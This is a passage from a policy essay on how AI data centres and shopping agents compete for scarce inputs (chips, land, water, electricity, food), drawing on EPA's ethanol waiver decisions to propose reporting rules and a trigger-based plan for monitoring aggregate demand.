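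Some towns can add capacity, and the developer may pay for it. Another Wisconsin town had less than 2 million gallons a day to spare when a developer asked for 1.2 million. The developer is paying over $100 million for upgrades, which protects residents from the cost. But in an Indiana district, apparently the one in the farmland study, a project to supply another 25 million gallons a day will take about six years, so a data centre there may not be able to run at full capacity until 2031.

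According to a Virginia county's records, raising one project's supply from 2 to 8 million gallons a day would limit the water available to nearby communities and impair their development. This can harm people who still have enough to drink, because it can prevent homes and businesses from being built. Companies can avoid the problem with dry cooling, but that takes more electricity, particularly on hot afternoons when the grid is already under strain.

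### How the three markets compare

| | How fast supply can grow | Is it a necessity? | How far the effect travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | Years, as new factories open | Not for survival, but many people need a phone for work or banking | Worldwide |
| Land | The total is fixed, though governments can allow building on more of it | Yes, for housing and food | Mostly the county, with smaller effects nearby |
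| Water | About six years for the Indiana project, and 20 or more for some new sources | Yes | Usually one water system |

Of the three markets, memory chips are the most like corn. They trade on a world market, so a data centre in Texas can raise the price of a phone in Kenya. This also leaves researchers with no unaffected region for comparison. But the extra cost is easier to postpone than a food bill, since people can keep an old phone for another year.

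AI demand for land and water affects fewer people than its demand for memory chips but can hurt them more, because a family can't import cheap land or easily replace its water supply. These effects should be easier to measure, since the many places without a data centre can serve as a comparison. The National Association of Realtors found no data centres in 92% of American counties, according to Real Estate News' *Will data centers impact housing* (2026). The main obstacle to measuring the effects on water is that companies rarely disclose how much they need on the hottest day.

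## What to monitor when the harm cannot be traced

Congress allowed EPA to cut the Renewable Fuel Standard's required volumes for a year if it finds that keeping them "would severely harm" the economy or environment of a state, a region or the country. Governors have asked for this nearly two dozen times since 2008 and oil refiners another 14 times, according to a Renewable Fuels Association count in AgWired's *RFA Urges EPA to Reject State RFS Waiver Requests* (2026), and EPA has refused every request.

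### The refusals of 2008 and 2012

Texas made the first request in April 2008. It wanted EPA to waive half of the mandate for the season starting that September, because expensive corn was hurting its cattle industry and families buying food. EPA explained its refusal in the Federal Register (2008) and has applied the same reasoning to every request since.

Texas argued that no single cause ever determines what happens to a state's economy, so Congress must have meant to allow a waiver whenever the mandate contributed significantly to severe harm. EPA replied that Congress had written "cause or contribute" elsewhere in the Clean Air Act but not in the waiver provision, so the mandate itself had to cause the severe harm. EPA added that under Texas's reading, the amount of harm the mandate caused would hardly matter as long as the total harm was severe.

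EPA also read "would" as requiring a generally high degree of confidence. To interpret "severely", it pointed to the Act's scale for smog, which runs from marginal through moderate, serious and severe to extreme. Under the law, EPA "may" grant a waiver, so it can refuse one even after finding severe harm.

To judge the evidence, EPA used a model from Iowa State University. About a thousand times, the model drew random values for harvests, oil prices and other uncertain quantities, then calculated the price of corn with and without the mandate. In 2012, after a severe drought, ten governors asked for relief from the mandate, and EPA ran an updated version of the model 500 times (Federal Register, 2012).

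| Effect of a one-year waiver | 2008–09 season | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it changed nothing | 76% | 89% |
| Average fall in the corn price in the other runs | $0.30 a bushel | $0.58 a bushel |
| Average fall across all runs | $0.07 a bushel | $0.07 a bushel |

Corn cost about $6 a bushel in the 2008 forecast, so a seven-cent cut is a little over 1%. EPA calculated that this cut would save the average household $4 a year on food. In the worst case, a waiver would cut the price by $1.38 and save the average household $79. A household in the poorest fifth would save $41, but that is about 0.4% of its income, three times the share for the average household.

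Other models gave Texas more support. Researchers at Texas A&M University estimated an average price fall of 34 cents and a 42% chance that the mandate mattered, or 88% if the harvest was a tenth smaller than they expected. A consultant's model gave a fall of $1.05. EPA objected that the Texas A&M model undervalued ethanol as a fuel, and that the consultant's model predicted a large effect from waiving a requirement that refiners were already exceeding.

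EPA's own forecast was also weak because it depended on an assumed oil price. Refiners want more ethanol when oil is expensive, and the Iowa State model assumed an average of $125 a barrel. When EPA tried $146, the chance that the mandate would matter fell from 24% to 12%. Oil then collapsed and averaged roughly $60 over the season, so the forecast was badly wrong, and the mandate was much more likely to matter than EPA had estimated. But corn also fell, to about $4 a bushel, which made severe harm less likely, so EPA's refusal may still have been right.

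The choice of comparison matters more than any of these inputs. EPA compared a year with the mandate to a year without it, and in both cases the distilleries already existed. Companies had over 13 billion gallons of capacity running or under construction by December 2007, and owners keep a distillery running as long as it covers its operating costs. By 2012 most refiners had also switched to making a gasoline base that needs ethanol to reach the right octane, and they could not easily switch back within a year.

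In 2012, livestock and food groups argued for a longer waiver because refiners would need time to adjust. EPA answered that the law limits a waiver to one year unless the agency renews it, and that longer forecasts would be too uncertain. So the more the industry had reorganised around ethanol, the harder it was to show that a waiver would help.

Carter and colleagues estimated that corn cost 32% more in the 2012 season than it would have without the ethanol boom. EPA found that suspending the law for a year would probably have had no effect. The two findings are compatible because a one-year waiver would not have reversed the boom.

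EPA has given relief for reasons that are easier to document than higher food prices. Production figures show when producers make too little advanced biofuel, and a small refinery can prove hardship from its own accounts, but a family that pays more for eggs has no similar record to prove its harm.

### The requests of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 the governors of Louisiana and Alabama asked the EPA for a partial waiver of the Renewable Fuel Standard for 2027, which they called "targeted, prospective and temporary" (AgWired, *Governors Move to Petition EPA for RFS Waiver*, 2026). They say the mandate adds to the cost of every gallon of gasoline and diesel, and would severely harm the economies of states that depend on farming, poultry and livestock.

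The mandate is probably not the main cause of high fuel prices. The war with Iran has restricted oil and gas exports from the Middle East since late February (Cobler, 2026, *Abbott declares disaster over high diesel prices in Texas*). Under EPA's 2008 reasoning, the governors would have to separate the mandate's effect from the war's and show that the mandate's effect is severe by itself.

Neither side's argument is very consistent. The governors say refiners would go on blending ethanol "wherever the economics support it", and the Renewable Fuels Association says wholesale ethanol is $1 a gallon cheaper than gasoline. If both are right, most blending would continue, and a waiver would do little to lower the price of corn. But the association also says that refiners won't blend ethanol unless the law requires it, and that a waiver would hurt corn and soybean farmers by reducing demand. This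 implies that the mandate raises crop prices, which livestock farmers have complained about since 2008.

Soybean oil could make this request different from the earlier ones. In 2012 EPA modelled only corn ethanol, which refiners had good reasons to buy anyway. Most of the growth required for 2027 is in diesel made from vegetable oil, and the American Soybean Association says a waiver would be a "major blow" to soybean markets. This demand is therefore more likely to depend on the mandate. It is less clear whether the mandate harms poultry farmers. Processors who crush more beans for oil also produce more soybean meal, which is chicken feed, so feed could get cheaper while cooking oil gets more expensive.

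By law, EPA has 90 days to answer a state's petition, so its answer would be due in early February 2027. The compliance year will have begun by then, although EPA asked in its 2008 guidance for requests to be made six months ahead.

Refiners can get a quicker kind of relief. In August the White House asked EPA to let small refineries blend less biofuel, hoping to lower pump prices, according to *White House pushes for more refinery waivers to ease pump prices* (Renshaw and Cavale, 2026).

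### Rules that do not wait for proof

Governments have also had to decide what to do about indirect land-use change, which nobody can trace to a particular fuel. Three have written rules that don't require proof of harm in each case, and each puts the burden of uncertainty on different people.

California gives every fuel a carbon score, and fuels that score well earn credits that their producers can sell. For crop-based fuels, the score includes a fixed charge for land-use change, taken from a model. Distillers know the charge in advance, and officials don't have to find the cleared forest. But the charge is the same for every gallon made from a given crop, so a producer can't lower it by buying from farms that cleared no land. Disputes about the model also become disputes about the charge.

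A carbon charge gives little protection to people who buy food. Estimated land-use emissions are lower when a model allows people to eat less, so under such a model a fuel that causes more hunger can get a lower charge. California has since added a limit on how much diesel from soybean and canola oil each company can earn credits for, which comes closer to restraining demand.

The European Union mainly limits how much fuel made from food and feed crops can count towards its renewable transport targets. The cap is never more than 7% of a country's energy use in road and rail transport. A second rule restricts fuels from crops whose farmland has been expanding into forests, peat and other carbon-rich land. Under the 2019 criteria, a crop was high-risk if more than a tenth of its expansion was onto such land. Only palm oil met the criteria, and it has to be phased out of the targets by 2030.

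The cap is the best of these rules for food buyers, because it limits how much fuel producers will want to buy in total, whatever the true elasticities are. The high-risk rule has the advantage of using observed land expansion instead of simulated prices, but a crop just below its threshold escapes it entirely, as soybeans did in 2019. A 2026 proposal would have phased out soybean oil by 2030 too, but the European Parliament voted to reject it on 8 July, according to a news item published alongside Voegele's article. Europe's biodiesel producers welcomed the vote. A phase-out can also fail if it only rearranges trade. If European refiners switch from palm oil to rapeseed oil, food companies can buy the palm oil instead.

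The United States did the opposite in 2025. Its clean-fuel tax credit, worth up to $1 a gallon, grows as the fuel's carbon score falls. That year's tax law excluded indirect land-use change from the score for fuel made from 2026 onwards. Even with GREET's low estimate for corn ethanol, the exclusion is worth about 16 cents a gallon to a distillery that already qualifies. As of July 2026, the Treasury planned to issue the final rules in November.

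Leaving the effect out makes the credit simpler and more predictable, and producers no longer have to depend on a number that ranged from 7 to 104 grams in published studies. But it also treats the effect as zero, which none of those studies found, so taxpayers pay extra if any of them is right.

EPA's waiver test and the tax credit both leave the risk from uncertainty with people other than fuel producers, while California and the EU make the producers bear some of it. All four policies decide who bears that risk, and so does a government that waits for proof before acting.

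### What data centre owners have to report

Even with electricity, where every large customer has a meter, almost nobody except the monitor of the PJM grid can estimate what data centres there cost other customers. The monitor can do so because it sees the power plants' bids and the demand forecast.

Under EU rules from 2024, the owner of a data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report its energy and water use each year, along with figures such as waste heat and renewable supply. The public sees only totals by country, which are enough to follow the industry's growth but not to work out its effect on prices. A site that draws 100 megawatts all year uses the same amount of energy as one that draws 200 megawatts half the time. But if the second site runs at full power on the coldest evening, when power is scarcest, it adds twice as much demand as the first.

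American federal figures are even less detailed. The Energy Information Administration's survey of utilities divides electricity sales among residential, commercial, industrial and transport customers, and data centres fall mostly into the commercial group with shops and offices. In early 2024 the agency ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their power use. A mining company and a Texas trade group sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the mining survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

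To estimate what prices would be without data centres, a researcher needs each site's hourly use, the offers from power plants, and the limits of the power lines. Utilities and grid operators already have all of this data. A regulator could require them to release the hourly figures after a delay, combined by district where they would otherwise identify a single site. Owners would object that competitors could infer details of their business from the figures. This is a fair concern about recent data, but a delay of a year would weaken it.

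Even complete records would support only short-run estimates. They would show how much cheaper power would have been last January if the data centres had switched off, but not which old plants would have closed or which new lines the utility would not have built.

### Making large users pay

A regulator can protect households from some costs without estimating what would have happened otherwise. Faivre and Cen describe an Ohio tariff that makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they have contracted for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 still pays for 85. Other customers might have to cover the cost of the remaining 15, instead of the 60 they might have had to cover without the tariff.

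The tariff does not address the price of power, so a data centre that uses exactly what it reserved can still raise the price in PJM's next auction.

A tax could reach further. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and several senators have proposed federal measures. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that considers data centres' energy use, while Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to contribute to a fund for infrastructure and other purposes. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, which makes it easier to enact than most regulation.

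Taxing the electricity that companies use encourages them to save power, while taxing the capacity they reserve encourages them to predict their needs accurately. The first tax is easy to administer if it covers all data centres, because utilities already measure electricity use. Taxing only AI is much harder. Faivre and Cen ask whether a search engine's electricity counts as AI use if developers later train a model on data from the searches. A tax in one state may also lead companies to build their next data centre in another.

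Such taxes probably wouldn't slow construction much, because power is a small part of what a data centre costs. Their main value to households is the revenue, which could lower bills or pay for new power lines or inspectors. A government needs only meter readings to collect the tax and give some of the money to people with high bills. It would need to estimate what would have happened without the data centres, which is disputed, only if it wanted the tax to match the harm exactly.

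### Many small purchases

Software agents that buy things are difficult to monitor because, whereas a data centre is one building with one meter, a large buyer made of agents might consist of thousands of small customers that have no contact with each other.

Suppose a city's shops and wholesalers sell 5 million sacks of rice a year, and 20,000 people use copies of the same shopping agent, with standing instructions to protect the household against price rises. When news arrives of a poor harvest, each copy buys ten extra sacks. One copy's order is 0.0002% of the year's supply and, with the elasticities of the first example, raises the price by less than a thousandth of one percent. Together, the copies buy 4% of the supply and raise the price by about 13%. Families without an agent also pay the higher price, and they are likely to be poorer.

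A reviewer who checked each of the 20,000 orders would approve them all, because each is legal, sensible for the person who asked for it, and too small to change the price on its own. The same problem arises when several data centres share a market. The harm comes only from the combined purchases, so somebody has to add them up.

Something similar happened before computers did the buying. In the summer of 1972, Soviet officials bought more than a quarter of the American wheat crop in separate deals with several grain companies, none of which knew how much the others had sold. Prices rose steeply, partly because harvests had failed elsewhere too. Congress then required exporters to report their foreign sales. They now report weekly, or by the next working day for large single-day sales. The Department of Agriculture publishes totals by crop and destination without naming the companies. The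 rule makes a large buyer visible while the buying is still going on, without forbidding any purchase or requiring anyone to prove harm.

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed some of the tools for doing this with agents in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024): identifiers that show which agent took an action, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), they added systems that tie an agent's actions to an accountable person or company. Both papers focus mainly on agents that do something wrong, so the tools need some adapting for cases where no individual agent does.

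An identifier helps only if it shows what the buyers have in common. In the rice example, the copies have 20,000 different owners, so a list of owners would look like a list of ordinary shoppers. The identifier would need to show that the copies run on the same model and follow the same kind of instruction. A shop can also learn from an identifier that its customer is an agent, and perhaps how much the agent is willing to pay, so shops could charge more to people whose agents carry one. Anyone who runs a downloaded model at home can leave the identifier off.

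Purchase logs contain enough information to reconstruct the total, but also many private details, such as medicines, gifts and political donations. If developers keep the logs, the largest of them would know more about demand than any shop or rival. A government keeping them would have a record of what millions of people buy.

Spending limits are easy to set and already common, and some new payment systems for agents let a user sign an instruction that fixes what the agent may buy and for how much. These limits protect the user from a runaway agent, but they don't protect the rice market, because 20,000 agents can each stay within a $500 limit and together spend $10 million. A limit on the total spending of one developer's agents would work better, but it would penalise a company for having many customers, and small rivals whose agents behaved identically would escape it.

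Reporting totals is the most promising of these options. Each developer or payment company would report how much its agents bought each week in a few categories of necessities, without names or individual orders. Because the copies might be spread over several developers, a public body would add up the reports and publish the result after a short delay. If it published too much detail too soon, sellers could use the information to raise prices together. Small developers could be exempt until their agents reached a certain volume of trade.

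There is little urgency about rice, because the agents tested with real money in late 2026 had budgets far too small to affect a price. The first problems seem more likely in small markets with a fixed supply, such as concert tickets, rental flats in one town or a medicine in shortage. But a reporting rule is much easier to introduce before an industry has come to depend on not having one, as the ethanol waivers show.

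### What existing AI safety rules cover

Developers' safety frameworks are not designed to detect harm caused through prices and competition for land. The framework OpenAI published in 2025 tracks whether a model could help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks that year were similar in scope. All three assess what a model is capable of, but a model needs no dangerous capability to make an ordinary purchase, such as ten sacks of rice.

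The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, requires developers who sign it to assess four risks in the most advanced models: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks, and the code's examples include economic security. A developer could therefore choose to study how its agents affect prices, but the code does not require it to count their purchases. The EU's definition of systemic risk also concerns the capabilities of the most powerful models, whereas the rice problem would be just as bad with a mediocre model that many people used.

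### A monitoring plan for one input

A regulator could monitor one scarce input, such as peak electricity in a single region, and act on a few published numbers without deciding who caused the harm. The figures here are invented.

| What to measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity: what all data centres together draw in the hour of highest demand | 1,600 megawatts |
| Share of the market: that quantity as a part of the region's peak of 20,000 megawatts | 8% |
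| Spare supply: how much more the region could deliver while keeping its safety margin | 500 megawatts |
| Baseline: what the regulator, two years earlier, expected data centres to draw by now | 1,000 megawatts |
| Trigger: share above 5%, and demand above the baseline greater than the spare supply | 600 is more than 500, so it applies |

The regulator counts all data centres as one buyer, so no owner can escape by pointing out that one building makes no difference. It publishes the baseline before anybody knows whom the baseline will favour. The comparison in the last row means that unexpected demand has used up more of the region's cushion than is left.

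Once the trigger applies, a new large user would have to wait to connect unless it brought its own supply or agreed to cut its use in the hours of greatest shortage. The restriction would end after a year unless the numbers still met the test. Nobody would have to show that data centres had raised anyone's bill. Extra demand does the most damage when supply is tight, whatever the cause, so the trigger would apply even if the spare supply had shrunk because a power plant closed, though this may seem unfair to the data centres.

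The history of ethanol offers a rough test of the idea. The baseline can be the schedule in the 2005 fuel law, which rose from 4.7 billion gallons in 2007 to 7.5 billion in 2012. Spare supply can be measured by corn in storage, which was about 1.3 billion bushels in the United States at the end of August 2007. Refiners used 6.9 billion gallons of ethanol that year, 2.2 billion more than the schedule. The extra ethanol took about half a billion bushels of corn, after subtracting the part returned as animal feed. The trigger would not have applied, although corn was already getting much more expensive.

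The result changes if the regulator also counts distilleries under construction. By December 2007, companies had 13 billion gallons of capacity running or on the way, 5.5 billion more than the schedule allowed for 2012. Producing the excess would take nearly 1.3 billion bushels, about as much as the country had in storage. So the trigger would have been about to apply on 19 December 2007, when the much larger mandate became law, four months before Texas made the first waiver request. One case chosen with hindsight can't show that the rule is reliable, but it does suggest counting what buyers have committed to buy as well as what they use. For data centres, that should mean counting signed contracts with a deposit, because many announced projects never open.

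The same five numbers would work for agents. Developers' weekly totals would give the quantity, and merchants' stocks would give the spare supply. If the trigger applied, developers could have their agents spread large precautionary orders over several months, which would be only a small burden on each user.

Such a rule can also block demand that does more good than harm. The data centre at the back of the queue might be used to develop medicines, and applying the same rule to other large users would delay a factory or a hospital. High prices also encourage investment in new power plants. Where power lines have spare capacity, a data centre can lower other customers' bills. The rule also favours users who are already connected, however wasteful they are.

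Blocking a project can be expensive. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts costs about $3.6 billion, so if the owner hopes to earn 10% a year, a year's delay costs about $360 million. If the data centre would raise the region's wholesale price by $1 per MWh, and other customers use 100 million MWh a year, they would pay an extra $100 million a year. The owner could compensate them in full and still be $260 million better off than by waiting, so a trigger that only blocked the project would leave both sides with less than they could have had.

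That is a good argument for letting buyers continue past the trigger if they pay the customers whose bills rise. The payment has to be a fixed amount per megawatt, set in advance, much like California's charge per unit of fuel. It will sometimes be too high and stop a useful project, and sometimes too low and leave households worse off. But a regulator who insisted on the exact amount would have to calculate what the price would have been without that one data centre, which is the same kind of problem Texas faced in 2008.
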